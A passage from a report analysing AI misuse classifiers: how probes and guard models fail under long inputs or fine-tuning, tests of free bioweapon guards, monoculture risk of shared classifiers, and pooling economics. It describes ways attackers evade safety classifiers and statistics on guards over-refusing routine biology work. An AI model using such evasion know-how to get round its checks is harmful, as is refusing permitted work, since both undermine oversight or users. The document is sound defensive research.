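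Most of the information was still in the model, though. Retraining a probe on the updated model recovered most of the loss. An easier repair, which realigns the new activations with the old ones and needs no labelled examples, fixed all 111 cases that needed it in a follow-up test. A company that publishes a model with a probe should therefore warn its customers to check the probe after fine-tuning, but those customers may not have to build a new one.

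### What long inputs did to Google's probes

A probe can fail when traffic changes, even if the model stays the same. Google trained most of its Gemini probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful cyber requests placed before, after or between large amounts of code. These test prompts could be up to about a million tokens long.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
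|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Google's selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as a prompted classifier | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The linear probe failed because it averages its scores over the whole prompt. Suppose 50 tokens of a harmful request each score 10 and every other token scores 0. In a 500-token prompt the average is 1, but in a million-token prompt it is 0.0005, which is below any sensible threshold. An attention probe learns to give more weight to the tokens that matter, but a million irrelevant ones can still outweigh them.

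Taking the highest-scoring token instead of an average solves this problem but can cause false positives. One such design caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, presumably because almost any large body of code contains something that looks suspicious. The probe Google selected computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest. It is nearly as accurate as an attention probe trained on long prompts, without needing that training, which cost 22 times as much.

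Another developer can't use Google's trained probe, but it can copy this design from the paper and skip the ones that failed. It would still need to test how its own probe handles other changes in traffic. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story.

Flash-Lite's result shows that classifiers that read text can also have trouble with long inputs. A developer whose users paste in whole codebases therefore can't rely on a test run by a developer whose users ask short questions, whichever kind of classifier they share.

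### Moving a probe to another model

Researchers have found ways to translate between models, though none seems ready for protecting against weapons. Bakker and Louizos start from the idea that two models may use different coordinates but still place the same texts close together, much as two maps with different grids show the same towns close together.

For safety monitoring, they ran 600 reference prompts, called anchors, through each model and stored the activations. They described every new text by its distance from each anchor, measured as the angle between the two sets of activations:

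distance = arccos(u · v ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖))

Here u holds the activations for the new text and v holds those for the anchor. Each text becomes a list of 600 distances, whatever the size of the model. A probe trained on one model's lists can score another model's lists without labelled examples from the second model.

On two safety datasets, moving the probe lowered its AUC from 0.949 to 0.864 and from 0.875 to 0.836. On average it kept about 85% of its advantage over chance. Results were worse for some model families outside the original group. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, the AUC was 0.575 on one dataset and 0.669 on the other, although the first figure is unreliable because the newer models gave very few unsafe answers.

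The losses were also larger when Bakker and Louizos measured how many harmful examples the probe caught at a false-alarm rate of 10%, which is far higher than a live product can tolerate. The experiments used fixed datasets, whereas a deployed probe has to withstand people who keep trying new attacks.

An alternative is to learn a direct translation between the activations of two models. *PRISM* (2026) does this between a small model and a larger one from the same family, to transfer ways of steering their behaviour. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes between two tiny models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters. The probes worked reasonably well on most datasets, but those for classifying code and languages did poorly until the researchers retrained them.

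Rival companies might be reluctant to use a learned translation, because fitting one requires activations from both models for the same texts. The anchor method would require them to share only the anchor prompts and the probe's weights. However, sharing the probe's training data brings most of the benefit of sharing the probe, because a developer that has the data can train a new one. This is simpler than translating a probe, takes little compute and should be more accurate.

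### Guard models that take a written policy

Most guard models have a fixed list of harms, so a developer that adopts one also adopts its maker's policy. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) gives the example of content that is fine in a cybersecurity research tool but harmful on a mental-health platform. Policy-adaptive guards are designed to avoid this problem by letting each developer supply its own rules.

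OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes. The larger has 117 billion parameters and, according to OpenAI, fits on a single H100, a common data-centre chip. Like OpenAI's internal safety reasoner, it reasons about the developer's written policy before it gives a label. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens, with definitions, criteria and borderline examples. It also warns that adding more policies to the same prompt causes small but meaningful losses in accuracy.

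The free version is somewhat weaker than the one OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model had to apply several policies at once and scored a point only if it got all of them right. The larger free model scored 46.3%, the internal Safety Reasoner 52.2%, and GPT-5 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's leading models, 43.2%.

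OpenAI suggests that it may be worth training a classifier specifically for more complex risks, because purpose-trained classifiers can still outperform the free model. Biological weapons are surely among those risks.

Shieldstral has only 3 billion parameters and skips the reasoning. The developer supplies an instruction, a yes-or-no question and the content to check. The model computes a raw score for each of the two possible answers and converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

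safety score = e^yes ÷ (e^yes + e^no)

If "yes" has a raw score of 2 and "no" has 0, the result is 0.88, and a developer using the default threshold of 0.5 would block the content. Because the model produces only one token, it takes much less compute to run than a guard that reasons first.

To prepare Shieldstral for policies it had not seen, Mistral had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that they violated one category but not a similar one. For example, a text might describe a kidnapping but no other violence. Shieldstral then had to answer questions about both categories.

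Calvi and colleagues found that adding the generated pairs to the public training data raised F1 on unfamiliar categories from 61.1% to 84.4%. F1 combines the share of violations that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The finished model scored 91.3% on a separate test, against 94.1% for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. On ordinary text-safety benchmarks, both scored 84.9%.

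Mistral ran this comparison itself, and language models wrote the test examples for unfamiliar policies. Most of the categories, such as identity theft and doxxing, also require only general knowledge. A developer can write a policy against helping to produce toxins, but the guard still has to be able to recognise a toxin.

### LatchBio's test of six free guards

LatchBio, a biotechnology software company, tested this within days of Shieldstral's release. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes its test of six free guards on 73 tasks from BioSecBench-Refusal, 33 hazardous and 40 routine. The danger in the hazardous tasks is hidden. In one published example, a user asks for help producing a protein, and only the sequence in an attached file shows that the protein is toxic.

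LatchBio pasted the data files into the prompts, ran each guard three times on every task and took the majority result. It gave Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard a short biosecurity policy, while the other guards used their own categories.

| Guard | Hazardous tasks caught | Routine tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% (25 of 33) | 55% (22 of 40) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% (8 of 33) | 28% (11 of 40) |
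| Shieldstral, most aggressive threshold reported | 24% | More than half |
| Shieldstral, threshold with the most correct results | 0% | 0% |

These are poor results. Llama Guard 4, the best of the six guards, was right on 58% of the 73 tasks, and a guard that approved everything would have been right on 40 of them, or 55%. Llama Guard 4 had some ability to tell threats from routine work, since it caught 25 threats and a guard that refused 55% of tasks at random would have caught about 18. gpt-oss-safeguard showed no such ability on these tasks, because it refused a slightly larger share of the routine work than of the threats.

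Shieldstral did worse than random at distinguishing hazardous tasks from routine ones. Its scores averaged 0.005 on the hazardous tasks and 0.072 on the routine ones, and its AUC was 0.41, so adjusting the threshold couldn't fix this.

The guards seemed to react to alarming words. Five of the six refused a request about a malaria gene drive, a way of spreading a gene through mosquitoes to control the disease, and four refused one about an Ebola diagnostic test. Llama Guard 4 has a category that covers biological weapons, but it flagged legitimate research under that category 34 times and real threats only three times. It caught the threats mainly as "Code Interpreter Abuse", which suggests it was responding to scripts and sequence files. If so, it might do much worse on a threat without attachments.

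The policy LatchBio wrote is partly to blame. In the gene-drive case, gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning identified the work as defensive, but cited the policy's condition that defensive work is exempt only if it provides no "uplift" towards dangerous biology. It concluded that a specific engineering design would provide some. That is a fair reading of the rule, which is badly drafted. The whole policy is 55 words long and has no examples, so it is much less detailed than OpenAI recommends. A better policy would probably have prevented some of the false refusals, but it could not have helped the guard identify what an unfamiliar sequence encodes.

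The test has other limits. It included only 33 threats, so Llama Guard 4's true detection rate on tasks like these could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 87%. LatchBio ran the test and also helped write the benchmark. It acknowledges that some of the guards were not trained for such tasks, and OpenAI had said that it added no biology data to gpt-oss-safeguard.

LatchBio also tested only input checks, so a classifier that checked the host model's answers might have caught more. Some refusals of routine tasks may not have been mistakes. Wintermute and colleagues say that these tasks are not "perfectly safe" and that a cautious developer might refuse some of them.

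### Would a better-funded classifier do better?

LatchBio's results show that a developer should not rely on today's free guards to stop sophisticated biological misuse. They are much weaker evidence about a shared classifier built with biology experts and a large budget, because none of the six guards tested was built that way.

Money alone may not be enough, however. Wintermute and colleagues tested systems that included the safety filters of four large developers. The systems refused between 1% and 62% of hazardous tasks, and nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often. The filters caused most of the refusals by blocking requests before the models could examine them. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself refused another 4%. Systems that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91), so the filters too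 seemed to be responding mainly to the wording.

The hazardous tasks are hard for any classifier that sees only the request, because finding the danger requires analyzing the data. When Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge whether the tasks were safe, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous ones, compared with 13% when asked to carry them out. The gain is small, and the filters blocked so many requests that few runs were left to measure. Still, a shared classifier could include a tool that compares sequences with those of known toxins and pathogens. The tool would work with any host model, and a cascade could limit its use to suspicious requests.

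There is more reason to be optimistic about false refusals. The BioSecBench-Refusal test used Anthropic's filters from before its August 2026 update, after which Anthropic diverted far fewer biology requests. Shieldstral's improvement on unfamiliar categories came from examples that Mistral generated for that purpose, and developers could share the cost of producing similar examples for biology. A fairer test of this approach would give the same 73 tasks to a guard trained on such examples, with a full-length policy and a way to look up sequences.

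## What happens if several developers rely on the same classifier and it fails?

Even a well-funded classifier will miss some attacks, and if several developers share it, those attacks will work against all of them. Security researchers call this kind of dependence a monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can wipe out.

### The monoculture argument

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that worms such as Slammer spread quickly because most of the world's computers ran Microsoft Windows, so nearly every machine had the same flaws. A spare machine protects against random faults, but not against an attack that works on both machines. The paper recommended that governments and critical industries run no single operating system on more than half of their computers. Few organisations diversified. Bruce Schneier, a co-author, said in eWeek's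 *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* that this was because a monoculture is cheaper, as you only have to support one thing.

According to Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, common software products suffer more infections because they are attractive targets and because an infection spreads easily when most machines run the same software. A shared classifier would also be an attractive target. People can spread a jailbreak by publishing it, although it doesn't copy itself from one company to the next as a worm does.

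Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that sharing an algorithm can cause harm even without an attacker. In their model, two firms each hire one person, and each can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second takes the next candidate from the same list, with the same errors, when a separate ranking might have found someone better. It can be rational for each firm to use the algorithm even though both would do better if neither did. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the loss does not seem grave.

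That loss arises because the firms compete for the same candidates. AI developers don't compete for dangerous requests, so we can infer little about misuse from the result, except that a choice that is sensible for each developer could be bad for them as a group.

### Four developers and one new attack

Suppose four developers each have a classifier with a 10% chance of missing a new attack. If the classifiers fail independently, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The chance that all four miss it is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%.

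| | At least one developer fails | All four fail |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent classifiers | 34% | 0.01% |
| One shared classifier of equal quality | 10% | 10% |

On average 0.4 services fail in both cases, but sharing makes them fail together.

Someone who wants help with a weapon can open accounts with all four developers and needs only one of them to answer. Four independent classifiers give that person four chances, so sharing one classifier cuts the chance of success from 34% to 10%. This is the reverse of the Windows case, where a few Macs would help a company whose Windows machines had all failed. Three working classifiers can't undo the harm from a fourth that failed.

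However, sharing makes it a thousand times more likely that all four services will lose protection at once. That matters if the harm grows with the number of unprotected services, for example because many would-be attackers use only one. It also matters because legitimate users would have no protected service to switch to during repairs. If only the most capable of the four models could give dangerous help, sharing would make no difference, because that model's classifier has a 10% chance of failing either way.

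Real classifiers also differ in quality. In *Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security), Schneier qualifies the 2003 argument by arguing that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component, so a more diverse network can be less secure. Suppose three of the four developers' classifiers each miss the attack 5% of the time and the fourth's misses it 40% of the time. The chance that at least one fails is 49%. If the fourth developer adopts one of the better classifiers, and it works equally well there, the chance falls to 14%. All four would still fail together only about 0.01% of the time, because three different classifiers remain in use. Developers can therefore get most of the benefit of sharing by helping the weakest developer, without all moving to one classifier.

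### How independent are separate classifiers?

The 0.01% figure is too optimistic, because separately built models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

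*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats different vendor names as weak evidence that two classifiers are independent, partly because developers train on overlapping public text and test against the same benchmarks.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Four models with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.8.

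To put that correlation into the four-developer example, assume that 39% of the time all four classifiers succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they are independent. The chance that at least one fails is then 25%, and the chance that all four fail is 3.9%. With a shared classifier, both would be 10%. These changes are smaller than they would be if the separate classifiers were fully independent, so sharing has less benefit and adds less risk.

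These numbers are only a rough guide, because Kohli's models were judging how sentences relate to each other, with nobody trying to fool them. Correlations between pairs of models also don't determine how often a whole group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that on 5.2% of mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is based on only 17 problems.

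Developers who train separate classifiers can still share a weakness if they use the same written policy. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write 48 versions of a program from one specification and ran them on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The researchers traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Similarly, if a shared harm policy leaves out a dangerous technique, four developers could train four separate classifiers that all allow it. Diversity still helped in the experiment, because having three versions vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

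Sharing a classifier also concentrates false refusals on the same users. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants independently. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none. Similarly, if a shared classifier wrongly blocked a vaccine researcher's request, every developer using it would refuse that request.

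### How much extra effort would a shared classifier attract?

The comparison so far assumes that the shared classifier faces no more attacks than each separate one did. That seems unlikely, since a jailbreak for it would work on four services. If each of y computers has a chance x of infection, Geer's *monoculture on the back of the envelope* gives the chance that at least one becomes infected as 1 − (1 − x)^y. The same formula gives the chance that y units of attack effort defeat one classifier, if each unit has an independent chance x of success.

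| Attack effort | Chance of failure at 10% per unit | Chance of failure at 5% per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 19% |
| 8 | 57% | 34% |

If each unit of effort has a 10% chance of breaking a classifier, the break-even point against four independent classifiers is four times the effort. Attackers would reach it if they had been splitting their time equally between the four classifiers and now spent it all on the shared one. Someone who needs only one service would still have a 34% chance of success, but the chance that protection fails at all four services would rise from 0.01% to 34%. If separate classifiers would have had correlated errors, as in the 25% case, the break-even point is a little under three times the effort.

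A shared classifier should therefore be better than the ones it replaces. If the developers use their joint budget to halve the chance of failure per unit of effort, break-even moves to about eight times the effort. Improvements on that scale seem possible. In Anthropic's red-teaming, participants found four universal jailbreaks in the older design and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one in the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. The 100-hour figure comes from a single attack, and the exchange classifier also faced fewer attempts.

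The formula leaves out a lot. Attackers presumably find the easiest weaknesses first, so later hours of work may achieve less, but attackers also learn from each other. Many of them probably already try the same jailbreak on several services, in which case a shared classifier would attract less than four times the effort.

Publishing a shared classifier's weights could greatly increase the effort attackers put into defeating it. They could test it privately as often as they liked, without risking an account ban. Developers would also lose the warning they get from failed attempts on their live services. This is a good reason to keep a classifier for weapons-related misuse within a closed group, either by running it as a joint service or by giving copies only to members, though each extra copy makes a leak more likely.

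### Combining a shared classifier with a developer's own probe

Developers could share a classifier that reads text and each add a probe for their own model. Anthropic's 2026 paper has some evidence for this approach. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores were less correlated with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe's score with the external classifier's stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two external classifiers helped only modestly.

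Anthropic trained the probe and both external classifiers on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from the probe's use of activations instead of text. If so, developers could pool their training data and still build classifiers that make different mistakes. However, both external classifiers were Anthropic's own, and classifiers from two companies might have less in common.

In the four-developer example, suppose the shared classifier misses an attack 10% of the time and each developer's probe independently catches half of what it misses. At least one service then fails 9.4% of the time (0.1 × (1 − 0.5⁴)), and all four fail 0.6% of the time (0.1 × 0.5⁴). The probes barely hinder an attacker who needs only one service, but they make simultaneous failure 16 times less likely. If each probe caught 90% of the missed attacks, the chance of at least one failure would fall to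 3.4%. Probes trained on shared examples would probably miss some of the same attacks, so the real gains would be smaller.

The order of the checks also matters, because in a cascade like Anthropic's, an attack that gets past the probe never reaches the external classifier. A developer who wants the classifier to back up the probe has to either set the probe's threshold low or pay to run both on all traffic.

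In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) give reasons for caution. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023. One probe distinguished ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well (AUC 0.93) but blocked none of 100 prompts optimised by an automated search. They also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair let through fewer attacks than its stronger member did alone. All seven safeguards together refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts.

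None of those pairs combined a guard model with a probe, and Anthropic's probe resisted attacks far better in the company's own red-teaming. But a developer can't assume that two safeguards are better than one just because they work differently. It has to test the combined system by attacking it and counting the false refusals.

### One fix for every developer

A shared classifier also lets its maintainer fix a weakness for everyone at once. Suppose each of four developers, working alone, would take 40 days on average to notice a new attack, and is equally likely to notice it each day. The first would notice it after about 10 days on average. With a shared classifier, that developer's report leads to a fix for all four. With separate classifiers, the other three stay exposed until they notice the attack themselves or the first developer warns them. A warning alone would provide much of the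 benefit, though each developer would still have to build its own fix.

A fix helps only once developers install it. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months before the Slammer worm exploited it. Geer and colleagues explain that many users didn't understand patching, and that operators of critical systems were afraid to install updates without testing them. A maintainer that runs the classifier as a service can update it for everyone immediately. Developers that run their own copies would face some of the same delay as Microsoft's users, because they would have to test each update and reset their thresholds.

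A bad update would also affect all four developers at once, for example by blocking ordinary chemistry questions. The maintainer could try each update on a small share of traffic first, but that would slow down urgent fixes.

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, propose keeping a software monoculture but automatically varying the copies. The maintainer of a shared classifier could similarly train several versions on the same data and give each developer a different one. An attack tuned to one version might then fail on the others, and the maintainer could still correct the data once and retrain them all. But an attack that exploited a gap in the shared policy would probably work on every version until somebody rewrote the policy.

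## When is it cheapest to build, buy or pool?

Whether pooling saves a developer money depends mostly on the developer's size. Pooling cuts the fixed cost, which is about the same for small and large developers, but it can raise the running cost, which grows with traffic. The dollar amounts in the worked examples are illustrative, except for suppliers' list prices.

### The rule for pooling

The rule compares one developer's first-year costs if it builds its own classifier with its costs if it joins a pool.

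| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| F | Fixed cost of building one classifier | $20 million |
| n | Number of developers splitting that cost equally | 4 |
| a | Adaptation cost for this developer | $3 million |
| g | Coordination cost for this developer, such as contracts, meetings and joint management | $2 million |
| V | This developer's yearly spending on inference | Varies |
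| r own | Running cost of its own classifier, as a share of V | 1% |
| r shared | Running cost of the shared classifier, as a share of V | 6% |
| L | Expected yearly loss because the shared classifier fits less well, including any added risk from a failure common to all members | $0 |

The two totals are:

cost of building = F + (r own × V)

cost of pooling = F/n + a + g + (r shared × V) + L

Pooling is cheaper when the second total is smaller than the first, which is the same as:

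F(1 − 1/n) > a + g + (r shared − r own)V + L

The left side is the part of the fixed cost that the other members pay, and the right side is all the costs that pooling adds for this developer.

The 6% and 1% are rounded figures from Anthropic's text-only cascade and its later system with a probe, respectively. A probe can't be shared between host models, so in the example the pool builds a text-only cascade, while a developer working alone builds the cheaper system with a probe.

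With these inputs, the other three members pay $15 million of the $20 million. Adaptation and coordination cost $5 million, which leaves a saving of $10 million to cover the extra running cost of 5% of V. Pooling breaks even when V, the yearly spending on inference, is $10 million ÷ 5%, or $200 million.

| Yearly inference spending | Cost of building | Cost of pooling | Result of pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
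| $50 million | $20.5 million | $13 million | Saves $7.5 million |
| $200 million | $22 million | $22 million | Breaks even |
| $5 billion | $70 million | $310 million | Loses $240 million |

The largest developers, which have the most money to put into a pool, would lose the most by running the pool's classifier on all their traffic.

### Changing the inputs

The break-even point depends heavily on the inputs. Each row below changes one input and holds the others constant.

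| Change | Break-even inference spending |
|---|---|
| None | $200 million |
| Fixed cost of $10 million | $50 million |
| Fixed cost of $40 million | $500 million |
| Two members | $100 million |
| Ten members | $260 million |
| Adaptation cost of $8 million | $100 million |
| Shared classifier adds 2% instead of 6% | $1 billion |
| Poorer fit costs $10 million a year | Pooling never saves money |

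Adding members soon becomes less helpful. Going from two members to four doubles the break-even point, but going from four to ten raises it by less than a third, because each developer already pays only a quarter of the fixed cost. The six extra members would probably also raise coordination costs. Making the shared classifier cheaper to run helps much more than expanding the pool beyond four members.

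L is the hardest input to estimate. Suppose a developer handles 10 billion requests a year and the shared classifier wrongly refuses an extra 0.1% of them. If each refusal loses 10 cents of business, the total is $1 million. At $1 per refusal it is $10 million, which cancels the whole benefit of pooling even before any extra running costs.

L also includes losses from misuse. If the shared classifier raised the yearly chance of an incident that would cost the developer $500 million from 1% to 2%, L would rise by $5 million. L can also be negative. A developer with little expertise might halve its risk from 2% to 1% by joining, which would raise its break-even point to $300 million. L counts only the losses that reach the developer, such as lawsuits and lost customers, so the rule leaves out most of the harm that an attack would do to other people.

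### A longer horizon

Comparing costs over a single year makes pooling look better than it is for a growing company, because the full extra running cost recurs every year but only part of the fixed cost does.

In the earlier illustration, upkeep costs $8 million a year after the first, so a developer working alone spends $36 million over three years to build and maintain its classifier. A member of the four-developer pool pays $9 million as its quarter share, $3 million for adaptation and, if coordination costs $2 million every year, another $6 million. Its total is $18 million, so pooling saves $18 million before running costs. But over the three years the extra running cost adds up to 15% of one year's inference spending, so the break-even point falls to $120 million of inference spending a year.

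A developer that starts at $50 million a year and doubles its spending each year would pay $17.5 million extra in running costs over the three years. It would end up only $500,000 better off, and in the fourth year it would lose money by staying.

A developer that already has a classifier gains less from pooling, because it has already paid to build its own. In the first year it would pay $10 million to join the pool, plus the higher running cost, to avoid $8 million of upkeep. Over three years it could save money, but only if it spent less than about $40 million a year on inference. Most companies that small would not have built a classifier.

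### Pooling only the data and tests

The developers can avoid the higher running cost if they share the materials for building a classifier and each train their own. Suppose $12 million of the $20 million goes on expert advice, training examples and tests that all four can use. The other $8 million pays for work that each does itself, including relabelling the data to fit its policy, training its probe and connecting the classifier to its product. With $2 million for coordination, each developer pays:

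$12 million ÷ 4 + $8 million + $2 million = $13 million

This is $7 million less than building alone. The saving is the same at any size, because each developer gets the same kind of probe-based system it would have built alone and pays the same 1% to run it.

For very small developers, sharing the whole classifier is still slightly cheaper. It saves $10 million minus 5% of V, which is more than the $7 million saved by sharing data and tests as long as V is below $60 million. Above that, sharing data and tests is better.

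The result depends on how much of the fixed cost developers can share. If that were only $4 million, each developer would save $3 million but spend $2 million on coordination, for a net saving of $1 million. If the shared cost were $2.7 million or less, pooling would save nothing. For a developer that spends billions on compute, even $7 million is a small sum, so it would probably join more for better data or stronger tests than for the money.

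### Sharing the second stage

A middle option is for each developer to train its own probe and for all four to share a text classifier as the second stage. The shared classifier would process only the exchanges that a probe flags, so it would cost little to run.

Suppose training and testing the second stage accounts for $3 million of the $8 million that each developer was spending in-house. The pool now pays for $15 million of work and each developer for $5 million. Each developer also spends $3 million on adapting the shared classifier and $2 million on coordination:

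$15 million ÷ 4 + $5 million + $3 million + $2 million = $13.75 million

Sharing the second stage as well saves $6.25 million compared with building alone, slightly less than sharing only data and tests saves. Splitting the extra $3 million of work saves each developer $2.25 million, but adapting the result costs $3 million. Sharing the second stage is cheaper than sharing only data and tests only if adaptation costs less than $2.25 million.

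Adaptation would involve more than setting one threshold. In Anthropic's production system, the final score for an escalated exchange is a weighted sum of the two classifiers' raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score

Those weights suited one probe and one text classifier. A developer with a weaker probe would probably want to rely more on the shared classifier, and each developer might have to choose its weights again after an update.

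The running cost also depends on how selective the probe is. Anthropic's system has a 0.8% overhead and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so each percentage point of escalated traffic costs about 0.15% of inference spending, or $7.5 million a year for a developer that spends $5 billion a year on inference. If that developer's probe escalated 8% of traffic instead of 5.5%, it would pay about $19 million more every year, three times what it saved by sharing the second stage. A large developer should therefore invest heavily in its own probe, even if it shares other parts of the system.

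### When buying is cheaper than building

A developer that buys classification pays for each request it checks. Let p be the seller's price per request, c the developer's own running cost per request, and q the number of requests it will check over the classifier's life. Building costs F + cq and buying costs pq, so building is cheaper when:

q > F ÷ (p − c)

A developer that runs its own classifier saves p − c on each request and needs enough requests for these savings to cover F. If the seller charges less than c, the developer never recovers F.

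*Amazon Bedrock*, AWS's price list for its AI cloud service, lists content filters at $0.15 per 1,000 text units. A text unit is up to 1,000 characters, so a text of 5,600 characters counts as six units. Through a newer interface, the content filters alone cost $0.07 and detection of prompt attacks costs another $0.08, for the same total. AWS also hosts both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard and charges by the token. Google Cloud's *Model Armor*, a screening service that works with any company's language model, costs $0.10 per million tokens after the first 2 million each month.

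To compare these prices, suppose an exchange has a 1,000-character request and a 3,000-character answer, or roughly 1,000 tokens. Suppose also that the host model costs half a cent to run for that exchange and the developer's own probe-based system would add 1%, so c is $0.00005. For gpt-oss-safeguard, suppose each check also needs a 500-token policy and produces 300 tokens of reasoning. F is again $20 million.

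| Service | Price per exchange | Exchanges needed before building is cheaper | Inference spending on that many exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS content filters | $0.0006 | 36 billion | $180 million |
| AWS-hosted gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | $0.000405 | 56 billion | $280 million |
| AWS content filters, newer interface | $0.00028 | 87 billion | $435 million |
| AWS-hosted gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | $0.000165 | 174 billion | $870 million |
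| Google Cloud Model Armor | $0.0001 | 400 billion | $2 billion |

The developer's own running cost matters as much as the seller's price. If it could build only a text-only cascade that added 6%, c would be $0.0003. That is higher than three of the five prices in the table, so building would never be cheaper than buying from those three services.

Upkeep also raises the volume a developer needs to justify building. At AWS's standard price, a developer saves $0.00055 per exchange by using its own classifier, so it needs 14.5 billion exchanges a year to cover the $8 million annual upkeep. At Google Cloud's price, it needs 160 billion. Below those volumes, it would never recover the $20 million.

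### Falling prices and free services

A seller's price cut can make buying cheaper after a developer has decided to build. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced an 80% cut in the price of content filters, to $0.15 per 1,000 text units. The old price works out at $0.75, or $0.003 for the example exchange. The cut raised the volume above which building is cheaper from about 7 billion exchanges to 36 billion. A developer with a volume between those figures that had just started building might have done better to buy.

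Some prices have fallen to zero. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation* (2024) lists a price of $0.10 per million tokens for its first moderation model, while Mistral AI's *Pricing* lists the successor as free. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* is also free, but its highest usage tier is limited to 500,000 tokens a minute. That is about 263 billion tokens a year, enough to check 263 million of the example exchanges. A developer that spends $50 million a year on inference would have 10 billion exchanges to check, about 38 times the limit.

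Sellers can charge so little partly because they spread the fixed cost over many customers. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models this for computer vision. When one company pays for its own system, automation is worth the cost for tasks that make up about 11% of the pay for the visual tasks studied. The share rises sharply when all companies with the same task use one service. Going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy, so wider sharing also makes it worthwhile to build a more accurate system. If classifiers follow the same pattern, those for weapons have the most to gain from shared funding, because they need to miss very little.

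### Comparing like with like

The break-even volumes above compare a $20 million classifier for weapons-related misuse with products built mainly for other purposes. Model Armor screens for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, "dangerous topics", leaks of personal data and malicious links. A cheaper general filter like this could not replace a frontier developer's biology classifier. F should therefore be the cost of building an equivalent of the product on sale.

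For ordinary moderation, that cost can be very low. Mistral charges customers $1 per million tokens to train their own small classifier and $0.04 per million tokens to run an 8-billion-parameter version. Training on 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each would cost $50 for one pass through the data, so almost all the fixed cost would be people's time. If two people spent six months on it at $400,000 a year each, F would be about $400,000. Running the classifier would make c $0.00004 per exchange. Building would then be cheaper than AWS's standard filters above about 700 million exchanges, and cheaper than Model Armor above about 7 billion.

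With that caution, the next table compares the first-year costs of all the options for three sizes of developer, using the earlier assumptions. The last two rows exclude what the customer spends on adaptation.

| Option | $50 million a year on inference | $500 million | $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build alone | $20.5 million | $25 million | $70 million |
| Pool the whole text-only classifier | $13 million | $40 million | $310 million |
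| Pool data and tests | $13.5 million | $18 million | $63 million |
| Pool data, tests and second stage | $14.3 million | $18.8 million | $63.8 million |
| Buy at AWS's standard filter price | $6 million | $60 million | $600 million |
| Buy at Model Armor's price | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |

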